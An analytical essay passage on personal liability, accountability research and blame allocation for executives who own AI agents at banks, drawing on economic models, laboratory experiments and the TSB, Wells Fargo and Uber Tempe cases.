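*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why increasing a fine eventually stops working. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they cannot pay more than they have. They may take too little care, or engage in a dangerous activity they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

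A standard way to make up for a low chance of punishment is to set the penalty at the harm divided by that chance. Missed errors under option A cost £700,000, so a 5% chance of punishment would require a £14 million penalty. Very few chief operating officers could pay that. Polinsky and Shavell made the same point about company presidents and chief executives, whose personal wealth is usually tiny compared with the damage from an oil spill or a chemical explosion.

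But a penalty just above £60,000, rather than the full £700,000, is enough to make the owner choose option C, which costs them only £3,000 of bonus. The penalty has to outweigh the decision-maker's own loss from taking care, and executives mostly spend the company's money on care. The wealth limit matters more when taking care would mean a large personal loss for the executive, such as cancelling a product on which their promotion depends.

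Shavell shows that limited wealth is less of a problem under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a person pays for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took too little care, so taking proper care removes the liability completely instead of only making an accident less likely. Suppose option C removed only half of the owner's 5% risk because some errors remained and the owner was strictly liable for them. The penalty would then have to exceed £120,000, twice the amount needed under a negligence rule that protected a careful owner.

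*On the Judgment Proof Problem* qualifies Shavell's result, which assumes that care requires effort rather than money. If care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence does. This matters most for a small business owner who pays for testing out of their own assets, and less for a bank executive who spends the bank's budget.

### The bank's own liability might be enough

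Some economists would ask why the state needs to punish the owner at all. If the bank has to pay for all the harm, it will want option C and can reward its managers for choosing it. For example, it could deduct 2% of the losses from the owner's bonus, as well as 2% of the spending. Option C's extra spending would still reduce the bonus by £3,000, but its lower losses would increase it by £12,400. The owner would choose option C without any threat from a regulator.

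Polinsky and Shavell accept this argument when the company can punish its employees enough. They give an example of what happens when it cannot. An accident would cause $500,000 of harm, and its probability is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is worthwhile.

The most the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay. It offers $32,323 if there is no accident, which would give a careful employee an average of $30,000 after the cost of taking care. But a careless employee would average $31,030, so the employee doesn't take care. If the state can also take $100,000 from the employee after an accident, the company has to raise the wage to $33,333 to compensate for the risk. A careful employee still averages $30,000, but a careless one averages $28,000,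 so the employee takes care. The company's total cost falls from $50,000 to $38,000, even though it pays a higher wage.

In that example, one employee controls the risk of an accident. On the refund desk, the owner resembles that employee much more than the reviewer does. The bank might be unable to punish the owner enough, because the owner could move to another bank before the errors come to light. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that employees may expect to escape punishment when it is hard to tell who in a team was responsible. Naming an owner in advance directly addresses that problem.

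The bank may also not want the owner to take care. If most of the harm falls on customers who never complain, the bank saves money by choosing option A. Even a bank that wants better controls has to rely on its managers to introduce them. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) note that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the burden of preventing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability for it. In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) considers managers prime targets for incentives because they influence employees, and thinks civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on how managers behave.

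A bank that profits from poor controls could also cancel out a penalty on the owner. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties on companies and managers when misconduct is profitable. Suppose customers bear all the losses from wrong refunds, so option A saves the bank £150,000. A 5% chance of a £100,000 fine costs the owner £5,000 on average. The bank could offer the owner an extra £6,000 for keeping costs down and still be far better off. The FCA stops firms from paying an employee's fine, but a higher bonus beforehand could have a similar effect. To prevent this, regulators would have to make the bank pay for the harm too, or impose a penalty that money cannot easily offset, such as a ban.

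Polinsky and Shavell recommend combining strict liability for the company with penalties for employees who are at fault. Even under option C, the bank misses 40 wrong refunds, which cost £80,000. If the bank had to pay only when it was careless, customers and others might bear that cost, and the agent would look cheaper than it was. The owner should not be penalised after taking proper care. The UK regime treats owners similarly, but it does not automatically require the bank to compensate for every error.

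Regulators can also punish a careful person by mistake. Polinsky and Shavell warn that employees who fear this may take too much care or avoid useful activities. Suppose an owner who has already chosen option C considers hiring six more reviewers for £300,000. The reviewers would reduce missed errors from 40 to 10, saving only £60,000. The bank and its customers would be £240,000 worse off overall, but the owner would lose only £6,000 of bonus. If a ban would cost the owner £500,000, the owner would be better off hiring the reviewers, mainly for self-protection, as long as this cut the risk of a ban by more than 1.2 percentage points.

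### Liability can discourage people from looking for faults

Strict liability encourages companies to prevent misconduct but can discourage them from policing it, because each fault a company discovers may increase what it has to pay. Arlen and Kraakman call this the "perverse effect" of strict liability. They distinguish preventive measures, which make misconduct harder without making the authorities more likely to catch the company, from policing measures such as monitoring, investigating and reporting. A bank that checks its own work, for example, will find mistakes, and its records may help others prove them.

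On the refund desk, a limit that blocks duplicate payments is prevention, and an audit of old refunds is policing. Suppose the desk misses 350 wrong refunds a year and the bank has to pay for only the 10% that outsiders can trace, so its expected bill is £70,000. An audit would cut the missed refunds to 200, but its records would let outsiders trace 40% of them. The total harm would fall from £700,000 to £400,000, while the bank's expected bill would rise to £160,000. A bank that cared only about its own costs would not carry out the audit.

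Arlen and Kraakman's solution combines strict liability with duties to monitor and report. A company pays a high penalty if it neglects those duties and a lower one if it fulfils them. The lower penalty is still based on the harm and the probability of detection, so the company keeps a reason to prevent misconduct. Admati and colleagues challenge part of this solution, finding that discounts for companies that report themselves or run compliance programmes can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. A discount would therefore have to be small enough that the bank never gained from allowing the errors.

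Arlen and Kraakman analysed the liability of companies, but an individual owner could also be tempted to avoid looking for problems. A chief operating officer who never plants test errors will have no report showing that the reviewers catch only 30% of them. The reasonable steps test reduces that temptation because it favours an officer who fixes problems promptly over one who avoided finding them. The officer still has a reason not to look if they expect to find a problem they cannot afford to fix, so the bank needs to give them a budget for repairs as well as testing.

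### Paperwork can replace real care

Investigators can check whether an owner held a monthly meeting or signed a risk assessment much more easily than whether the owner thought carefully about the risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that when a job includes several tasks and an employer rewards the ones it can measure, workers will move their effort away from the ones it cannot. Their main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They show that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when a good measure of one task is available.

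They did not discuss compliance paperwork, but their reasoning applies to it. Suppose the owner could spend £25,000 on documents that change nothing on the refund desk but look impressive to a regulator. The documents reduce the owner's risk of punishment from 5% to 2%, while option C reduces it to zero. If the penalty is £100,000, the owner compares:

| Choice | Bonus lost | Reduction in expected penalty | Net benefit to the owner | Total cost, including errors |
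|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A plus documents | £500 | £3,000 | £2,500 | £825,000 |
| Option C | £3,000 | £5,000 | £2,000 | £330,000 |

The owner chooses the documents, even though the penalty is well above the £60,000 that was enough before. A penalty above £125,000 or a more sceptical regulator would make option C more attractive again. If the documents reduced the risk only from 5% to 4%, they would be worth £500 to the owner.

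Evidence of results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, is harder to fake if someone outside the desk plants the errors. Even then, reviewers could learn to recognise the test cases and relax on the real ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that constraints can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. A bank doesn't need to judge how carefully the owner thinks about duplicate payments if its software blocks them automatically. They recommend giving each employee tasks that are either mostly easy or mostly hard to measure. A compliance team could keep the records, leaving the owner more time to examine the agent and talk to the reviewers.

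Their model also gives a reason to have a single owner, since they find that just one person should be responsible for each task. The model is simplified, with two workers who divide many small tasks. The result supports making one executive responsible for the agent's limits and another for independent checks, but it doesn't require one person to be responsible for everything the agent does.

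## What experiments show about accountability, care and blame

In the economic model, people take more care when they could lose something from a failure. Moral theory doesn't settle whether an owner's liability helps the reviewer. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of that assumption and that question in controlled experiments. Most participants were students with little at stake, so the results are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

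### Accountability and trust in automation

People are bad at checking a computer that is usually right. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly eight simulated flights each, pressing buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had a computer aid that alerted them to these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

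The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the others.

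The aid alerted these students to 94% of events, but on average they guessed that it had alerted them to 81%. They expected it to make mistakes fairly often and still didn't check it, so warning reviewers that the refund agent can be wrong may do little to make them look harder.

Accountability can help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar simulation in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) and found that students made fewer of these errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students, who tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes than the others, but only if they weren't held accountable.

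The result for professionals was less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline-style automation on pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but that is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. Pilots already answer for their aircraft every working day, so a little extra accountability in a simulator may add nothing. The same could be true of an executive who has held regulated jobs for 20 years.

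Even a fall in missed errors may not mean that people are judging better. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, make this point about intelligence analysts looking for countries that are secretly building nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence is ambiguous, and no amount of pressure lets an analyst read it correctly every time, but pressure can change which mistakes the analyst makes. An analyst who fears missing a weapons programme will accuse countries on weaker evidence, and more of those countries will be innocent.

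Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 refunds, five of which are wrong. The reviewer catches two of the five and rejects ten valid refunds. After a warning from the manager, the reviewer catches three but rejects 60 valid ones. The manager's report on missed errors would show an improvement, even though 50 more customers were denied money they were owed. To know whether accountability is working, a bank has to count both the wrong refunds that were approved and the valid ones that were rejected.

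In most of these experiments, the person held accountable also did the checking. The results therefore support holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, provided they have enough time, more strongly than they support holding an executive accountable. An executive takes care in other ways, such as approving budgets, reading reports and deciding whether to believe them.

### When accountability makes people think harder

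Research on how accountability affects judgement is closer to an executive's work. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. In an earlier review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reached a decision than in the result.

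Without these conditions, accountability can make judgement worse. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which it made people more defensive, more cautious about any risk, and more easily distracted by barely relevant information.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) explains much of this with three strategies. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, which takes little effort. People who don't know tend to consider several sides of the issue, because they can't predict the objections. People who have already committed themselves mostly look for reasons they were right.

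A senior manager at a bank could use all three. Before the refund agent goes live, the chief operating officer still has an open mind and knows that a regulator may later ask for reasons, so accountability should encourage careful thought. Once the officer has approved the agent and its two reviewers, a bad monthly report is evidence against the officer's own decision, and personal liability could make the officer slower to accept it. This is a good reason to have someone who did not approve the agent, such as the chief risk officer, judge the test results.

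Executives also try to find out what their audience wants. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend time with pollsters to gauge public opinion. A bank can similarly hire lawyers and former regulators to find out what the regulator wants. If they report that the FCA likes to see a human approval step, the officer may add one without thinking much about whether it works.

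Experiments with working professionals suggest that accountability has both good and bad effects outside the student laboratory. The research group Accountable Governance gave professional regulators a task with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved their judgement, as measured by decision time and recall, and they did not give too much weight to what they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

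The advertising staff are probably the better comparison for a chief operating officer, who answers to a chief executive as well as to the regulator. The chief executive may want cheaper refunds, and could easily have more influence than the FCA if the officer meets the chief executive every week and the FCA once a year.

### Judging the process or the outcome

An organisation can judge people mainly on how they made a decision (process accountability) or on how it turned out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reviewed the experiments comparing the two. People who had to explain their process usually did better. They gave more realistic probabilities, searched for information more thoroughly and were less likely to keep putting money into a failing project because of what they had already spent.

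One explanation is stress. People who know they'll be judged only on the result may worry about things they can't control, which makes their thinking more rigid. People who expect to be safe if their method is defensible can concentrate on it. But outcome accountability did better in some cases. In one set of experiments, it reduced performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to take in a whole pattern at once.

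The reasonable steps test is mainly a form of process accountability, because it depends on what the senior manager did to prevent the breach. The experiments therefore support it over a rule that punishes the owner for every wrong refund. Under such a rule, an owner might become defensive about early errors when the bank most needs to hear about them.

Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people who had to explain their process did not know what the evaluator considered a good process. They had to look for a method that almost anyone would accept, which made them think. Employees of a large organisation usually do know which forms, committees and consultants count as good practice. Process accountability can then reward them for following an accepted practice, such as having a person approve every refund, even when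 the practice is defective.

The FCA's reluctance to publish a checklist therefore has a psychological advantage, because executives who cannot predict the regulator's questions have more reason to think about the system itself. Publishing worked cases would keep some of that advantage, since managers would still have to work out how each case differs from their own bank.

A second problem with the comparison is that some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may have come from being treated with respect. The experimenters usually interviewed participants about their process, which may have made them feel that their views mattered, while participants in several of the outcome conditions just received a bonus for good results. Patil and colleagues note that changing one or two words can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand. An executive who receives a letter from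 an enforcement lawyer is unlikely to feel that their views are valued.

Outcome measures also have a weakness, since people can manipulate them. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. An owner judged on the number of wrong refunds could relabel some of them as goodwill payments.

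### Punishment for a delegated decision

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people can escape punishment by delegating a decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a decision-maker, a deputy and two recipients. The decision-maker could split 20 points fairly, giving everyone five, or unfairly, giving nine each to the decision-maker and the deputy and one to each recipient. The decision-maker could also hand the choice to the deputy, who could not refuse it. A recipient could then spend one point to take up to seven points from other players. Each point was worth three Swiss francs.

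Other students played two variants. In one, the decision-maker could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time. In the other, the decision-maker could either choose the fair split or delegate to the deputy. The table shows the average punishment when the result was unfair.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the decision-maker | Points taken from the deputy |
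|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decision-maker delegated and the deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decision-maker delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The decision-maker could only be fair or delegate, and the deputy chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to the deputy cut the decision-maker's punishment by more than two-thirds. Decision-makers delegated more often when recipients could punish (56%) than when recipients could not punish anyone (17%). Delegating also earned them more on average (5.93 points) than choosing either the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73).

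In a version with ten rounds, recipients continued to punish mainly the deputy. Decision-makers delegated more often over time, in 53% of the first five rounds and 66% of the last five.

An organisation that adds a reviewer could shift blame in a similar way. The die is a rough stand-in for an agent that acts without human approval, and decision-makers who left the choice to it received more than twice as much punishment as those who left it to a deputy. If people see an AI agent like the die, an owner who lets the agent pay refunds alone will keep most of the blame, while an owner who adds a reviewer will pass much of it to the reviewer. The owner would then have a selfish reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer caught nothing. But people may think that an AI agent, unlike a die, has intentions, or they may blame the company that built it.

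The deputy in this game also had more freedom than a refund reviewer. The deputy knew which split was fair and could choose it, so punishing an unfair deputy was reasonable. A reviewer who approves a wrong refund was usually trying to get it right.

Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, removed most of the deputy's freedom by offering only a choice between two unfair outcomes. Delegating still reduced the decision-maker's punishment, and the deputy was punished more than when the decision-maker chose directly, despite having no way to make the result fair. The laboratory experiment deliberately created something close to a moral crumple zone.

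The exception was a deputy who could only start a random draw between the two unfair outcomes. Recipients did not punish that deputy more. Making a choice seems to attract blame even when no option is good. A reviewer who must either approve a refund without checking it or miss the daily target faces a similar choice.

### Blame depends on what people know about the desk

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility. They start with how likely people thought the unfair outcome was before anyone acted, then calculate how much each player's action raised that probability. Each player's responsibility is their share of the total increase. This measure explained the pattern of punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

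The same method can divide responsibility for a wrong refund. Suppose a customer expects a properly staffed desk to let 30% of wrong refunds through, but the owner's decision to hire only two reviewers raises that to 70%. When a reviewer approves a wrong refund, the probability becomes 100%. The shares are:

- Owner: (70% − 30%) ÷ (100% − 30%) = 57%
- Reviewer: (100% − 70%) ÷ (100% − 30%) = 43%

Now suppose the customer knows nothing about the staffing and assumes that every refund desk misses 70% of errors. The owner's decision no longer seems to have raised the risk, so the customer puts 100% of the blame on the reviewer, even though the facts are the same. Evidence about staffing and catch rates could therefore protect a reviewer from blame more than listing an executive's name on a register would.

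According to *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022), observers such as managers may exaggerate how much a user contributed to an outcome, even when they know something about the system. They may also hold users responsible for harm when the users were right to trust the system. The paper suggests showing both users and observers how well the system performs and how much the human really contributes. At the bank, a manager could give the same refund to ten other reviewers, with the same screen and the same two minutes, before deciding on discipline. If eight of them also approved it, the mistake would be weak evidence of carelessness.

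### When the person and the machine are both wrong

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read about imaginary accidents in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver had primary control and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

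A wrong refund has the same structure when the agent proposes it and the reviewer fails to stop it. If the result applies to refunds, adding a reviewer could reduce how much people blame a faulty agent. But a death on the road is far more serious than a wrong refund, and the participants were judging strangers in a short story. A bank manager knows the reviewer, which could make the manager's judgement kinder or harsher.

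### Vague goals for an AI

Delegation can also make people more willing to lie. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting a higher die roll, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to an AI by setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest.

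The participants did not have to tell the AI to lie, because they could ask it for profit and leave the method to it. A chief operating officer could similarly tell the team building the refund agent to "minimise unnecessary payments" without ever ordering it to refuse valid claims, and could later truthfully deny having given such an order.

An owner's written responsibilities should therefore cover the agent's goals and instructions, as well as its limits and staffing. The participants were dividing small bonuses, and Köbis and colleagues did not test whether liability would have kept them honest. Still, their results are a reason to check what an owner asked for, even if the owner was not involved in any individual refund.

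### How to test named ownership directly

None of these experiments made a named executive liable for an AI system and then measured how the executive or the reviewer behaved, or whether the reviewer was blamed less. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment comes closest on blame, and its results are discouraging. They suggest that knowing who is in charge does not by itself protect the person who makes the final choice. Recipients knew who had delegated the decision, but they still took three times as many points from the deputy as from the delegator.

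Real owners differ from those decision-makers in ways that could help. The decision-maker and the deputy earned the same amount and had no written duties, whereas an executive earns far more than a reviewer and has accepted responsibility for the reviewer's workload in advance. The recipients could punish anyone they liked, but a regulator has to apply a legal test and give reasons.

Researchers could test blame directly by showing bank managers a report of 400 duplicate refunds and asking what should happen to the reviewer. The report would have four versions, differing only in whether they named a responsible executive and whether they mentioned the two-minute allowance. Comparing the answers would show whether naming the executive, mentioning the allowance or doing both made managers more lenient.

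An experiment on care would take longer. Experienced managers could run a simulated refund desk for several rounds, with a budget they could spend on reviewers, testing or documents. Only some would know that they would have to explain their decisions to an expert after a serious error. The researchers would need to record the errors that reached customers, the valid refunds that reviewers rejected, and the amount spent on documents.

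## Who was punished in real failures

Participants in experiments on blame lost a few francs, but after real failures people have lost jobs and money, and some have been convicted of crimes. Comparing the people who could have prevented a failure with the people who were punished for it shows whether the blame fell on those in control.

### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a British bank, moved to a new computer platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost at once, and all 550 branches had problems. The failure affected 1.9 million of the bank's roughly 5.2 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer. His case is a useful precedent for AI agents because he was held responsible for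 a complex system that another company built and ran.

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014, but its contract allowed it to keep using Lloyds's systems until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell took TSB over in 2015 and wanted to save money by moving it to a UK version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would design, build and operate this platform with 85 suppliers, none of which had a contract with TSB for the work. Once the data had moved, going back to Lloyds's systems would be practically impossible.

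Abarca joined TSB from Sabadell, where he had also been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca shows that TSB had clearly recorded his responsibility for the migration. His Statement of Responsibilities covered designing and managing it, and he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make its systems unstable.

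### The questions Abarca did not ask

On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm they were ready. Three did so within a day. On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. The letter mentioned the suppliers' confirmations, but SABIS did not pass them on at the time, and most had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. The fourth supplier replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to commit the bank to leaving Lloyds's systems.

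On 17 April Abarca told the board in writing that SABIS was prepared. His one paragraph on SABIS's assurance ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memo recommending the migration was 972 pages long, but the board never received the letter in which SABIS gave that assurance.

The PRA concluded that SABIS and its suppliers had partly been expressing good intentions rather than reporting completed work. Its criticisms amount to four questions that Abarca should have asked:

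- What had the suppliers actually written, and which tasks had they not finished?
- Had SABIS checked their answers or only collected them?
- Did SABIS still stand by its letter of 5 April once the last tests were complete?
- Did problems with the services that had already moved mean that SABIS was not ready to run the rest?

Abarca had reason to ask the last question months earlier. TSB had moved a few services in advance, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. In October 2017 he and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults and that recovery had been too slow. That month the chief risk officer also warned the board that TSB still could not understand the risks of relying on SABIS. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

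### How fair the finding was

The PRA decided that Abarca acted outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position by relying on the letter without further investigation or challenge. It did not expect him to find faults in the software himself. It charged him under the Senior Manager Conduct Rule on compliance rather than the duty of responsibility, but both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps.

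Abarca had some points in his favour. He had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017. External consultants had produced more than 40 reports on the programme, and the bank's risk and audit teams gave the board their own opinions. He shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, and the board chose to go ahead. The PRA accepted that he had always intended to wait until the bank was ready, and it made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness. He settled, so no tribunal tested the case. SABIS might also have answered any questions from him with another confident letter.

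One of the most damaging mistakes was to test only one of the new platform's two data centres, which were meant to run together so that customers could still use the bank if one failed. TSB had planned to test both together, but in the last few weeks before the migration it accepted a proposal from SABIS to change the plan. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB criticises the bank for making this decision informally, without documenting or escalating it. After the migration, errors in how the two centres were set up to work together stopped customers from using the app and internet banking.

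The bank's technology department had not recognised the change as a risk, so nobody assessed it. The PRA faulted the bank for this, but based its case against Abarca on his supervision of SABIS. Even a clearly named owner can miss a critical decision in their own department if staff don't realise they need to report it.

A chief operating officer could easily receive a similar letter about the refund agent, in which the supplier says it is confident that its new model will handle complaints correctly. After Abarca's case, the officer would be unwise to pass that assurance on to the board without asking for the test results, a list of any unfinished tests and the supplier's record on earlier updates.

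### How the PRA calculated the fine

The PRA first checks whether the person profited from the breach, and Abarca had not. It then set a figure of £116,600, which was 15% of his £777,356.86 income for the 2017–18 tax year. It chose 15% partly because of his seniority and the scale of the disruption. It had also warned TSB that an operational failure might hurt a young bank more than its established rivals. The PRA did not lower the figure for Abarca's cooperation and clean record, and it saw no need to raise it for deterrence. He received a 30% discount for settling early and paid £81,620, or about 10.5% of a year's income.

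TSB received the same discount. The Bank of England lists TSB's fines as £29.75 million from the FCA and £18.9 million from the PRA, a total of £48.65 million. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to LeapRate. Its fines were nearly 600 times what Abarca paid, but he had far less money than a bank, and a public finding of this kind can also damage an executive's career.

Whether such a fine changes behaviour depends on how likely executives think they are to be fined. In the earlier refund desk example, better testing cost the owner £3,000 of bonus. A fine of £81,620 would outweigh that loss only if the testing cut the owner's chance of being fined by more than about 3.7 percentage points.

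The delay weakens the threat further, especially for an executive who expects to change jobs. The PRA fined TSB four years and eight months after the migration and Abarca almost five years after it. He had given up his senior management function in August 2019.

The regulators punished TSB and one executive but no junior employees, which is what supporters of named ownership want. But their decisions do not cover how TSB treated the staff who agreed to test only one data centre.

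### Wells Fargo dismissed branch staff first

The US bank Wells Fargo punished low-level employees first. Between 2002 and 2016, its employees opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and other products, largely to meet sales targets. The bank admitted the facts in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. Between 2011 and 2016, it investigated more than 23,000 employees over their sales practices and dismissed more than 5,300. Almost all of those who were dismissed or resigned worked in branches.

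Many of these employees had done something seriously wrong. Some forged customers' signatures or moved customers' money into new accounts without permission. They were closer to a refund reviewer who approves a friend's false claim than to one who misses an error in a two-minute review. But their managers put them under extreme pressure, sometimes explicitly telling them to break the rules, and many believed they could lose their jobs if they missed a target.

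The leaders of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches and set the targets, were best placed to stop this. They had known about the problem since at least 2002, when the bank dismissed a group of employees at a branch in Colorado. In 2004 an internal investigations manager called it a "growing plague". By 2012 regional executives were regularly complaining to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, that the targets were too high, but she refused to make fundamental changes.

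Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, found that the bank usually dismissed employees for misconduct without asking what had caused it. The directors' figures suggest that sales targets were a large part of the cause. Customers put more than a trivial amount of money into about 90% of new accounts in 2005. Despite years of dismissals, that share had fallen below 80% by 2012, as the targets became harder to meet. It rose above 95% by 2016, after the bank had slowed the growth of its targets and started to check sales more closely. These two changes overlapped, so the figures do not show how much each contributed.

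The number of dismissals should also have alerted the board. Tolstedt and her risk officer kept it from the directors, who learned of the 5,300 dismissals only when the bank settled with the authorities in September 2016. A bank that uses an AI agent for refunds could avoid this by telling its board how many reviewers it disciplines each year, since a rising number may mean the job is impossible to do well.

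The US had no equivalent of the SMCR, but it was clear at Wells Fargo which executive ran the branches. This did not protect junior staff, because the bank investigated their conduct for years before it properly investigated hers.

### The executives' penalties grew, then shrank

The board acted against Tolstedt in September 2016, about 14 years after the dismissals in Colorado. It took back $19 million of her unvested shares and later cancelled stock options worth $47.3 million. In February 2017 it dismissed four other executives for cause. Senior leaders lost more than $180 million of pay in total. The board was more lenient with executives who had made a genuine effort to challenge the targets, which gives future managers a reason to speak up.

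The government took longer to act. Wells Fargo agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined former chief executive John Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking. Banking Dive reports that Tolstedt received a $17 million fine and a lifetime ban. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination but avoided prison.

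Three other executives fought their cases. In January 2025 the OCC ordered Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's former risk officer, to pay $10 million, former chief auditor David Julian to pay $7 million, and Paul McLinko, another audit executive, to pay $1.5 million. All three appealed. In April the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, together less than 2% of their original penalties (OCC, 2025). It later settled with Russ Anderson without a payment and lifted her ban, as American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports.

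The retired judge who had heard the cases told American Banker that dismissed branch staff would probably find the auditors' fines "laughable". The judge suspected that the OCC had settled because it expected little support from the appeal courts. Russ Anderson's lawyers said that the case had never had merit and that the OCC's in-house tribunal was unfair. The settlements don't establish who was right about her conduct, but they show that a large penalty against an executive with good lawyers may not last. The bank's insurance paid for the executives' lawyers, whereas few branch employees could afford to fight a dismissal for years.

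### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes to prevent more of them, reported in November 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme.

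The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Managers could check videos of the drivers but rarely did.

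Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, but not Uber or any of its executives. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum.

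Vasquez could have watched the road, which gave her more control than a refund reviewer with two minutes per case, so her conviction is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. But Uber could have kept a second person in the car or monitored drivers' attention, and it did both when it resumed testing. The driver's immunity in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act would not have protected her, because a test car is not an authorised self-driving vehicle.

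### When a senior person takes the blame

A named owner could also become a scapegoat, especially if the chief executive or the board made the important decisions. People often cite two American security chiefs, Joe Sullivan of Uber and Timothy Brown of SolarWinds, as warnings of this.

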